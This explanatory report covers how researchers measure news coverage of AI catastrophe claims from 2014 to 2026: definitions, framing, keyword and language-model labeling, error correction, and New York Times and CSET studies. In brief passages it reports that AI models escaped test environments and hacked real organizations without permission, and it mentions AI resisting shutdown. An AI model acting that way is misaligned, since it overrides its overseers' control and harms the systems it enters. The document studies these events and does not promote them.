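# News coverage of AI catastrophe claims, 2014 to 2026: how much, from whom, after which events, and with what effect on policy

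## Catastrophe claims about AI and how news attention is studied

Since about 2014, newspapers, broadcasters and podcasts have carried warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very large numbers of people, end humanity or permanently take control from humans. Communication scholars and computer scientists have tried to measure how much of this coverage there is, who supplies the warnings, which events prompt it, and whether it changes what the public worries about or what governments do. No published study appears to cover the whole period with one method, and the existing studies differ in their sources, dates and definitions.

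The amount of coverage seems to depend on more than what a warning says. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." The thread soon dominated headlines and cable news, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Similar warnings had been public for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the same danger. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared Coxon's more than 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's post criticized company priorities, while Coxon's said when AI could kill everyone,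 but a gap of fifteenfold or more is hard to explain by wording alone.

### What counts as a catastrophe claim

A catastrophe claim is a statement that AI could kill very large numbers of people, end humanity or permanently take control from humans. An extinction claim is a catastrophe claim that all humans could die. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for sorting public talk about AI, similarly separates existential risks, which would wipe out the species, from catastrophic risks, which would harm a great many people, often because someone misused a powerful system. This report counts claims about both kinds of risk, whatever the cause of the disaster, so it includes warnings about an AI-designed plague and about a machine that resists shutdown. It also counts statements hedged with words such as "could" or "might".

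The definition excludes much alarming news about AI. It leaves out present harms, meaning damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, fraud, surveillance or lost jobs. It also leaves out forecasts of mass unemployment, because they predict neither mass death nor a permanent loss of control. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, do kill people, but a story about them qualifies only if it also makes a claim about scale or lost control. The first headline in the examples below is real and comes from Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026); the others are invented.

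| Kind of claim | Sample headline |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe claim | Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans |
| Present harm | Deepfake of finance chief costs company $20 million |
| Job loss | Chatbots will replace a third of call center staff, bank predicts |
| Autonomous weapons | Army tests drones that pick their own targets |

The summer 2026 headline "Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing" is a borderline case. The models had left a test environment and entered real computer systems without permission, so humans lost control of them for a while, but nobody died and the loss was not permanent. Under the definition above, the headline alone does not qualify, but the story would if it quoted someone who called the episode a preview of a takeover. Researchers could reasonably count the headline anyway, which would raise their totals for that summer.

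### Asserting, reporting and rebutting

A columnist is asserting a catastrophe claim when she argues in her own voice that AI will kill everyone unless governments stop it. A reporter who writes that a researcher believes this is reporting the claim, and a critic who lays it out to argue against it is rebutting it.

The Associated Press story on Coxon, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), is straightforward reporting. Huamani attributes the warnings to Coxon, notes that they echo earlier concerns inside and outside the industry, and says that neither Coxon nor the two companies answered requests for comment. Marcus (2026) wrote a rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, after Coxon appeared with the CNN host. Marcus argues that AI already causes harm and that a constant focus on end-of-the-world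 fantasies has made matters worse. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story.

All three kinds add to the attention catastrophe claims receive. Marcus and Ball each published an article about extinction even though they wanted less talk of it. A count of stories that contain a catastrophe claim will include their work unless the researcher also records each writer's stance, so researchers can't use such a count alone to tell how many journalists believe the claim.

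Reporting a claim can also slide into asserting it. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, stresses that the word "could" makes Coxon's sentence a description of a possible outcome, and that repeating the warning without it turns the warning into a deadline. Morris sees a related shift in coverage of the extinction statement, a one-sentence warning signed by leading researchers and executives and published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Morris suggests that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long horizon, while headlines implied that credible authorities thought the end might be near. The statement gave no date or probability, which left editors considerable room for interpretation.

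### Content analysis and frames

Most of the numbers on AI coverage come from content analysis, in which researchers sort texts or broadcasts into defined categories by fixed rules and count the results. Klaus Krippendorff's standard textbook, excerpted in AcaWiki's *Content analysis*, describes the aim as "making replicable and valid inferences from texts." Replicable means that a second reader using the same rules should sort the same articles the same way. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used the categories in the MIT domain risk taxonomy to calculate what share of each country's articles reported on each category of AI risk. The shares differed significantly between countries for every category except privacy and security.

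A simple count gives a passing mention in the twentieth paragraph the same weight as a front-page headline. Entman (1993) complained in *Framing* that coders often tally positive and negative messages without measuring how prominent each one is, and so misrepresent what most of the audience takes in.

Entman's solution was to look for frames, the angles from which stories present an issue. In Entman's account, a writer frames a situation by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, and a full frame defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgment and recommends a remedy. For example, Cold War news presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their actions as atheistic aggression, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

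The best-known evidence that framing matters is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts. Participants chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described the safer program as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when they described it as letting 400 people die.

The Coxon thread could be framed as whistleblowing or as publicity. In the whistleblowing frame, the problem is reckless development, the cause is a race between companies, and the remedy is law. The publicity frame makes the problem a company that frightens people to look powerful. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that many people took the supporting post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, for either a communications blunder or fear marketing before a stock market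 listing. A frame analysis would clearly separate the two accounts of the thread, which a count of catastrophe claims would treat alike.

Frames also spread beyond journalism. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined 371,312 newspaper articles, about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the three main disputes it identified was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Catastrophe claims are one argument for slowing down, though people also argue for it on other grounds.

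### Agenda setting, and what coverage does not measure

Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public and politicians consider important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about.

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, by McCombs and Shaw, was the first well-known test of agenda-setting. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks they coded the newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts that served the town, separating major items from minor ones by length and position. The emphasis on the main issues in major items had a correlation of 0.967 with the voters'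 ranking of those issues, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the campaign had only about five main issues and near-perfect correlations are easier to get with so few. More important, a correlation does not establish whether coverage influenced readers. Editors may follow their readers, or both may respond to the same war. McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations were consistent with agenda setting but did not prove it. The same problem applies to any claim that AI coverage made the public afraid.

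News coverage does not measure public opinion, because readers may skip a story, disbelieve it, or find it important and still disagree with it. Entman notes that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. Finding out what people came to think requires surveys or experiments.

The amount of news coverage does not measure the size of a risk. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compared causes of death in the United States in 2023 with mentions in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. According to the figures in Ara's *What do we die of* (2025), heart disease accounted for 29 percent of the deaths in the comparison and 4.1 percent of the Times' coverage of causes of death, while terrorism accounted for under 0.001 percent of deaths and 18 percent of coverage. Editors favor exceptional events, and Acisu (2025),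 who documented the method, wrote that the team never expected coverage to match deaths. AI catastrophe has no past frequency to compare with its coverage, so nobody can use this method to judge whether the subject is overcovered or undercovered. Davila Montenegro notes that researchers can still study mechanisms, test components and question experts.

The tone of AI coverage is an equally unreliable guide. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the implied lesson of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories drew cautionary lessons more often than the others, by 15.1 percentage points. But North American news was more negative in general. In a comparison set of 4,000 articles on other subjects, a North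 American article had an estimated 40.8 percent chance of being negative, compared with 33.1 percent for North American articles about AI. Adjusting for negative tone reduced the gap in cautionary lessons to 5 points. Most of the apparent North American worry about AI was therefore associated with the region's generally more negative reporting.

Records meant to track harm can also reflect attention. After Coxon resigned, the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, listed the warning as its own entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Using the number of entries in that monitor to measure danger therefore means counting some warnings as well.

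Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade," in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Such a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so a heavily covered warning may still be true.

### p(doom) and the four narratives

News stories often reduce a catastrophe claim to p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in online forums and reached a wider public in 2023. Axios' survey of the debate gives 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, as high as 20 percent for Elon Musk, and over 10 percent within a decade for Hubinger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the probability at less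 than 0.01 percent.

These figures are not directly comparable. Hubinger's is the chance of extinction by a certain date, while Amodei's is the chance of a bad outcome, not necessarily extinction, with no date attached. Some people also assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will be built, while others account for the chance that it never will be. Axios also points out that 10 percent can express great uncertainty when used inside a laboratory, but a passenger who heard the same odds for a flight would not board.

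Catastrophe claims compete with other accounts of what AI means. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues described four such narratives about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from a co-author's university, sets them out:

- **Existential risk:** future systems could escape human control, with results as bad as human extinction.
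- **Effective accelerationism:** development should go fast, because the benefits outweigh risks that its supporters consider minimal.
- **Immediate societal risks:** deepfakes, environmental costs and unequal access deserve priority over speculative dangers.
- **Balanced risks:** governance should address existential and immediate dangers together.

Gilardi and colleagues warn that each narrative may serve commercial, political or other interests, and that a dominant one can skew research and policy. Their categories do not exactly match those in other schemes. Morris sorts American media talk into Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy, and includes terrorists who use AI to build weapons under Doom. That scenario is also a catastrophe claim, but it fits poorly in an existential-risk narrative about systems beyond human control. Two teams could therefore report different amounts of "doom" in the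 same newspapers without either making a mistake.

### Main moments, 2014 to 2026

- **2014:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, with its thought experiment of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips.
- **December 2014:** The physicist Stephen Hawking tells the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.
- **March 2020:** The philosopher Toby Ord publishes *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival.
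- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The pause letter calls for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems.
- **May 1, 2023:** News breaks that Hinton has left Google and is warning about AI.
- **May 30, 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, and OpenAI's board fires and then reinstates its chief executive, Sam Altman.
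- **May 2024:** Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, leave the company amid disputes over safety.
- **September 2025:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **February 2026:** Sharma resigns from Anthropic and warns that "the world is in peril."
- **July 2026:** More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.
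- **Summer 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic announce, about a week apart, that their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems.
- **September 8, 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic and posts the warning on X.

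## How researchers count catastrophe coverage

Researchers who count catastrophe claims in the news have to choose outlets, retrieve their stories about AI, decide whether to label whole stories or parts of them, apply and check the labels, and divide the count by some total. A mistake in an early step carries through to the final number, where readers usually can't see it.

### Choosing outlets and retrieving stories

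Some researchers study a single newspaper. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles dated 2016 to 2025. A single archive is fairly consistent, but a business newspaper may cover AI differently from a tabloid or a local paper. Other researchers search databases that cover many outlets, such as Nexis and Factiva, which sell access to newspaper text, and GDELT, a free index of online news from around the world. Studies of television use captions or transcripts.

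Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos searched GDELT for their six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. The searches covered January 2022 to October 2024 and returned 921,057 links. They kept only links to outlets on a list from the Media Cloud project, which removed aggregators and press-release services and left 178,172. They could download the text of only 31,252 of those (17.5 percent), because the other pages had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up wall.

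Paywalls and dead links removed more than four-fifths of the eligible stories before labeling began. Of the remaining stories that reported harms from AI, 836 came from Forbes and 366 from the New York Times. If subscription newspapers give extinction warnings more or less space than free sites do, careful labeling of the remaining stories can't reveal the difference.

Archives also change over time. Web pages disappear, databases add and drop publications, and newspapers revise their stories. Older links are more likely to have stopped working, so a researcher who collects three years of coverage all at once will probably recover less of the first year than of the last, and coverage will seem to grow faster than it did. Dates can change too; the Journal articles in Shen's archive carry the time of their latest update, which may be later than the day they first appeared.

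News agencies also complicate the count, because many outlets publish the same report. If 40 newspapers run the Associated Press story on Coxon, a researcher can count 40 stories to measure how widely the warning spread, or one to measure how many journalists decided to write about it. Automatic matching removes identical copies but will miss some that local editors have shortened or given a new headline. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, used only print editions to avoid duplicates, so they missed anything that appeared only online.

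Finding AI stories in an archive is difficult because search terms can miss relevant articles and match irrelevant ones. Zai and colleagues left "AI" out of their search because it also matched unrelated text, such as authors' initials, so they missed articles that never spelled the term out. Shen accepted "AI" only in capitals, which excluded the surname Ai and web addresses ending in .ai, and dropped "LLM" because it can also mean a law degree. The six-country study used 40 search terms drawn from frequent phrases in New York Times articles and in reports of AI incidents. The terms include "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so the total may include stories about headsets or missiles that are unrelated to AI, which would lower the apparent share of AI coverage that concerns catastrophe.

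Searches return many stories that are barely about AI. Zai and colleagues retrieved 2,594 articles and kept 1,588. The rest mentioned AI only in passing, for example in an event listing or a note that a company worked in the field.

### Story, paragraph or sentence

Researchers usually count stories, partly because databases return stories, but this ignores how prominent the claim is in each one. Counting paragraphs gives more weight to sustained discussion. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had crowd workers label New York Times coverage by paragraph.

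Shen used a stricter rule for whole stories when checking articles by hand. A story qualified if its title clearly named a harm or risk from AI, or if at least one complete paragraph explained how AI creates or increases a harm. This rule excludes passing mentions, which suits a study of AI risk in general, but it would probably also exclude many catastrophe claims, since reporters often give them only one quoted sentence.

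Percentages can differ considerably depending on whether researchers count stories or the harms mentioned in them. Most stories about AI harms mention several, so a particular harm can appear in 10 percent of stories but make up only 3 or 4 percent of all the harms mentioned.

### Keyword search

The easiest way to label stories is to search for a phrase. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), Nerlich searched Nexis in June 2023 for articles that contained "existential risk" along with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers.

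Such a search misses many catastrophe claims because people word them differently. Hawking warned that AI could "spell the end of the human race," Elon Musk called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes," and the extinction statement refers to "the risk of extinction from AI." A story could quote all three without using the phrase "existential risk." Nerlich had to look outside the collected articles for a BBC News summary of the extinction statement, though the BBC may have been absent only because the search covered newspapers.

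Searches for the phrase also return stories that make no claim about AI catastrophe. A publisher might call chatbots an existential risk to newspapers, or an interview might cover AI in one paragraph and the existential risk of climate change in another. Nerlich's earliest British match, a Daily Telegraph article from 2007, was about a television series whose presenter celebrated humanity's growing power to "manipulate and mould nature almost to our wishes."

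Researchers describe these two kinds of error with two fractions:

- **Precision** = flagged stories that really contain the claim ÷ all flagged stories
- **Recall** = flagged stories that really contain the claim ÷ all stories that contain the claim

A longer word list usually raises recall and lowers precision. Shen searched for articles containing at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 risk terms, such as "danger", "fear" and "crisis". The search returned 7,787 articles, some of which used the risk terms about something other than AI.

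A fixed list of search terms also becomes outdated as language changes. Nerlich quotes a 2022 article in the Independent on how "existential" had shifted from personal angst to the fate of the planet. When drafting the post, Nerlich knew "alignment" only from car tires, but soon saw it everywhere as a term for making AI follow human values. A list from 2015 would miss "p(doom)" and understate recent coverage, while a list from 2026 might miss older language, such as the tabloids' nickname "centre for Terminator studies" for a Cambridge research center on existential risk, and exaggerate the growth. Researchers can test for this by reading a random sample of AI stories from each year and noting which claims the list missed.

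### Human coders

Trained coders can recognize a catastrophe claim in any wording and record whether the writer asserts, reports or rebuts it. Zai and colleagues gave eleven coders two training sessions and three rounds of test coding, then had them read coverage from eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States.

Two coders who guessed would still agree some of the time, so researchers correct for luck with a statistic such as kappa:

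kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The coders in this study reached 0.70 when assigning frames. The version they used sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, so with seven categories, a kappa of 0.70 would mean that coders agreed about 74 percent of the time.

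A high overall reliability score can hide complete disagreement about a rare category. Suppose two coders each flag 10 of 1,000 stories as catastrophe stories, with no overlap. They still agree on the 980 stories that neither flagged, so a version of kappa that assumes 50 percent agreement by chance is 0.96. Krippendorff's alpha, which estimates chance agreement from how often the coders actually use each category, is about −0.01. A study of catastrophe claims therefore needs a reliability figure for that category alone.

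Broad categories also limit what coders can measure. Zai and colleagues put predictions of extinction on the negative side of a "boon and bane" frame, along with portrayals of AI as a creepy technology. Even if coders agreed perfectly, their total for that category would not be a count of catastrophe claims.

The main drawback of hand labeling is the time and money it takes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes large-scale hand labeling as often slow, expensive and inconsistent. A method that uses eleven people to label fewer than 2,600 articles would be hard to extend to a decade of world news.

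### Topic models

A topic model groups words that tend to occur together, without the researcher defining what to look for. The standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. If an article is 70 percent regulation and 30 percent computer chips, the chance that a given word is "Senate" is 0.7 times its probability in the regulation topic plus 0.3 times its probability in the chips topic. The software looks for the topics and mixtures that best fit the words in the archive, and the researcher then works out what each topic is about.

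Shen's model produced 18 topics from the Journal articles. One topic mixed jobs and employees with patients and health. Shen read the 20 leading articles in each topic and kept the topic if at least five of them discussed harm from AI, which left 14 topics. Under this rule, up to 15 of the 20 leading articles in a retained topic could be about something other than harm from AI.

The next step was to compare each topic's 50 most probable words with the definitions in the MIT risk taxonomy. The part of the taxonomy that includes AI pursuing its own goals against human interests received a weight of zero because no topic's vocabulary was close enough to the definition. The articles still included at least one such story, headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction." Labels can also lead readers to overestimate coverage of a risk. The peaks in Shen's "misinformation"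 series came mainly from news about AI laws and policy.

Zai and colleagues ran a more elaborate topic model on the articles that their coders had read. Its shares for most frames were roughly similar to the coders', but it classified more positions as negative because it relied on the emotional tone of words without their context. A separate program for identifying speakers attributed 32.8 percent of the voices to politicians, compared with 3.2 percent in the hand coding. It could not distinguish politicians who were speaking from those who were only mentioned. Topic models are useful for exploring a large archive, but they seem a poor choice for counting a specific, uncommon claim.

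### Large language models and the six-country study

A large language model can apply a written definition to tens of thousands of stories, coding each one as a human would. The six-country study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for three tasks.

**Filtering.** The researchers read 300 randomly chosen articles and found that 77 percent described at least one effect of AI, good or bad. They then gave GPT-4o their definition of an effect and had it judge whether each article described one. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when there are no errors, was 0.82. GPT-4o found an effect in 20,935 of the 31,252 articles in the full set, or 67 percent. This is ten points lower than the researchers' figure for the sample, which suggests that the filter may have discarded some relevant stories.

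GPT-4o next wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect it found in the remaining articles, which produced a list of 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. The researchers checked 50 articles and judged the summaries sound in 48. In one of the other two, GPT-4o had missed harms, and in the other it had listed a harm with no direct link to an AI system.

The researchers preferred summaries to quotations because the meaning of a sentence often depends on the rest of the article. But a summary of only the harm leaves out the writer's stance, so an alarmed editorial and a column that ridicules the idea could have the same summary.

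GPT-4o then assigned each harm to one of the seven domains in the MIT taxonomy. On 300 harms that the researchers had labeled by hand, its average F1 was 0.90, and its F1 for the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations was 1.00. That domain does not match catastrophe claims, because it covers both AI that seeks power against human wishes and software that is merely unreliable or hard to explain. It also leaves out weapons that people build with AI's help, which the taxonomy puts under malicious actors.

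The instructions printed in the paper's appendix list 32 categories instead of the MIT ones, and they define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, in the same words they use for ethical impacts. This looks like a copying error, and it is unclear whether GPT-4o received these instructions.

The researchers calculated their percentages from the 12,385 articles that reported harms. The safety domain appears in 2,366 of those articles, which is 19 percent of them but less than 8 percent of all the AI articles the researchers downloaded.

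The same team gave existential risks a separate category in a study of 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). Two of the researchers independently labeled 1,060 harm summaries, with an agreement of 0.97 (Krippendorff's alpha), and placed 38 in the existential category. GPT-4o put 36 of those 38 in the category, along with 12 others, for a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.75. This study's instructions contain the same faulty definition, so GPT-4o may have relied on the category's name. Its F1 averaged only 0.60 across all categories, so the team analyzed only those with a recall of at least 0.7. That rule does not limit false positives.

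A language model that scores well on a test sample can still produce labels that lead researchers to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. The risk ranged from 5 percent for detecting humor to more than 65 percent for classifying frames or ideology with some models and prompts. Trying a few rephrased prompts was usually enough to make a nonexistent effect look statistically significant.

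Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o or the ones in that experiment, and they probably make fewer mistakes. But model performance accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain, and results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable. The researchers also found that 100 human labels alone protected against false positives better than 100,000 labels from a model.

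### Correcting for errors in a rare category

Suppose a method flags 5 percent of AI stories as catastrophe stories. The method has missed some real cases and flagged some stories by mistake. The share it reports is therefore a mixture:

observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The false-positive rate is the fraction of stories without the claim that the method flags anyway. Solving for the true share gives:

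true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

If a method flags 5 percent of AI stories as containing a catastrophe claim, and has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the true share is (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8 percent. In 10,000 AI stories, about 385 would contain a catastrophe claim, and the method would find 308 of them. It would also flag 192 of the other 9,615, so 38 percent of its 500 flags would be wrong. That share is high despite the low false-positive rate because stories without the claim outnumber stories with it by 25 to 1.

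This problem gets worse as the claim gets rarer. If 300 of 100,000 stories on all subjects contained a catastrophe claim, the same method would find 240 of them and wrongly flag about 1,990 others. This is one reason researchers narrow the archive to AI stories before they look for catastrophe claims.

Precision also depends on how common the claim is at the time. If a surge raised the true share to 20 percent, precision would increase from 62 percent to 91 percent without any improvement in the method. Precision measured in a busy month therefore doesn't apply to a quiet one.

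Even a low error rate may have substantially inflated the 27-country study's count of existential-risk coverage. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 12 of 1,022 summaries as existential risk, a false-positive rate of 1.2 percent. The study reported existential risks in 7.24 percent of articles that reported harms, but it counted an article if any one of its summaries, about three on average, was placed in that category. If the errors fell at random, about 3.4 percent of the articles with no existential claim would get at least one false flag, and the true share would be nearer 4 percent than 7. This estimate is rough because errors probably cluster in certain articles and 38 cases is a small number. Some of the errors may also be defensible, because Allaham and colleagues found that GPT-4o mostly confused categories that were both plausible.

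Researchers seldom make such corrections. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed 48 studies that used trained classifiers on text. Researchers reported measures such as precision or recall in 85 percent of these studies, but corrected the results for errors in only one.

The simple formula assumes that a method makes the same kinds of errors everywhere, which is often untrue. TeBlunthuis and colleagues examined Perspective, a program that detects toxic comments with 92 percent accuracy. It wrongly labeled comments as toxic more often when they disclosed a person's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when Perspective's labels were used, but this relationship disappeared with human labels. A classifier that mistook vivid language for catastrophe claims could make tabloids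 look more alarmist than financial newspapers. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend using a hand-labeled sample to model the errors, and in their simulations this worked even for biased classifiers. For coverage over many years, the sample would need stories from different periods and kinds of outlets.

### Three measures of attention

The last step is to decide what the number of catastrophe stories should be compared with. There are three common measures, all for the same outlets and period:

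- **Raw count** = number of stories with a catastrophe claim
- **Share of AI stories** = stories with a catastrophe claim ÷ all AI stories
- **Share of all news** = stories with a catastrophe claim ÷ all stories

They can move in opposite directions. In the invented example below, a group of newspapers publishes 100,000 stories in each of two years, and far more of them are about AI in the second year.

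| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All stories | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| AI stories | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Catastrophe stories (raw count) | 50 | 300 |
| Share of AI stories | 5% | 3% |
| Share of all news | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The raw count of catastrophe stories and their share of all news both grow sixfold, while their share of AI stories falls by two-fifths. A regular reader of these newspapers would see the warning six times as often, even though a smaller proportion of AI stories would contain it. Depending on the measure, a writer could truthfully report that catastrophe coverage had grown sharply or that journalists writing about AI had turned to other subjects.

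The raw count is the easiest of the three to misread, because it also rises when a database adds newspapers. Nerlich's Nexis timeline shows a marked increase from around 2017, but it gives no totals, so the increase could reflect more alarm, more news about AI or a larger archive. Dividing by all stories corrects for archive size. Shen reports that AI-risk articles rose from 0.31 percent of the Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. That figure covers every kind of AI risk, and a long article about AI is likely to contain a word like "threat" or "fear". Without also knowing what share of the Journal's AI stories mention risk, readers can't tell how much of the increase came from greater attention to risk rather than more coverage of AI.

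## Newspaper coverage from 2014 to 2022

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) has the longest record of AI coverage before ChatGPT, drawn from a single newspaper, the New York Times. Fast and Horvitz collected more than 3 million articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016 and kept only the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 in all. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, rated each paragraph on how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which hopes or concerns from a fixed list the paragraph expressed.

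### Fear of losing control in the New York Times

One concern on the list was "loss of control", meaning humans losing control of powerful AI systems, such as Skynet in the Terminator films. Fast and Horvitz counted an article if at least one paragraph had this label. The share of AI articles expressing this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. AI articles also became much more common after late 2009, so a regular reader would have come across the fear far more often.

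The tripling is based on few cases. Workers found 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years of the newspaper, fewer than eight a year on average. The 1980s baseline covers four years and probably only a handful of articles. Fast and Horvitz quote, as an example, a 2009 story about computer scientists debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the scientists' panel, so he had helped create some of the coverage he and Fast were measuring.

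Because many of the concerns were so rare, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if even one of the three workers had chosen it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that at least one worker had marked:

| Worker votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Recall is perfect in the first row only because Fast and Horvitz did not search the paragraphs that all three workers had left unmarked, so they could not find any cases that everyone missed. The workers often disagreed. As the last row shows, all three recognized the military concern in only 18 percent of the paragraphs that expressed it.

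Nobody ran the same test on loss of control. If its precision was also 0.81, about 187 of the 231 mentions were labeled correctly, but precision tends to be lower for rarer claims. If false labels made up a constant share of coverage, they would add the same amount to the early and late shares, which would make the ratio between them smaller. They could exaggerate the trend if the kind of story changed, for example if the newspaper began to review more films about rebellious machines and workers marked the plots as concerns.

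The category also differs from catastrophe claims, since it could include a temporary loss of control that kills nobody. Fast and Horvitz put the idea that a "singularity" might replace or kill humans in a separate category, and killer drones in another. They reported no totals for those two, so nobody can add up the catastrophe claims from the published figures.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was even slightly above the midpoint of a five-point scale, and the workers rating the articles agreed on whether one was optimistic or pessimistic only 70 percent of the time. The fear of losing control grew even though most coverage was optimistic.

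To see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a simple classifier on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Concern about loss of control rose there too. But because the classifier learned from those labels, any misunderstanding the workers shared would also have affected the Reddit results.

### The "Killer Robots" peak of 2015

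Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a much larger set of outlets for *Contending Frames*. They searched 7.9 million articles published between 2012 and 2020 by 325 American sources in the LexisNexis database, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then used lists of phrases to look for four frames: AI as a competition, an economic gold rush, the end of work, and "Killer Robots".

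Killer Robots was the rarest frame, with 480 occurrences compared with 1,702 for competition. Its share of AI articles peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame, and had dropped to 0.2 percent by 2020. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that early concern about military AI might have become less salient, at least temporarily.

There were 96 Killer Robots articles in 2020, twice the average of 48 a year from 2012 to 2019. Their share was low because the number of AI articles had grown so much. Dividing the 2020 counts for the other frames by their reported shares gives roughly 56,000 AI articles for that year, about 45 percent of the total for 2012 to 2020. Some of that growth may have come from sources that LexisNexis added during the period, which Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for.

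Press releases distributed by PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire made up 43 percent of these AI articles. Companies seldom warn that their own products could destroy humanity, and PR Newswire supplied only 27 of the 480 Killer Robots articles. Those 27 were less than 0.1 percent of its AI articles. The New York Times supplied 3 percent of all the AI articles but 121 of the 480 with the frame, and those 121 were roughly 3 percent of the newspaper's AI articles. The 0.2 percent figure for 2020 therefore probably understates how often newspaper readers came across the frame.

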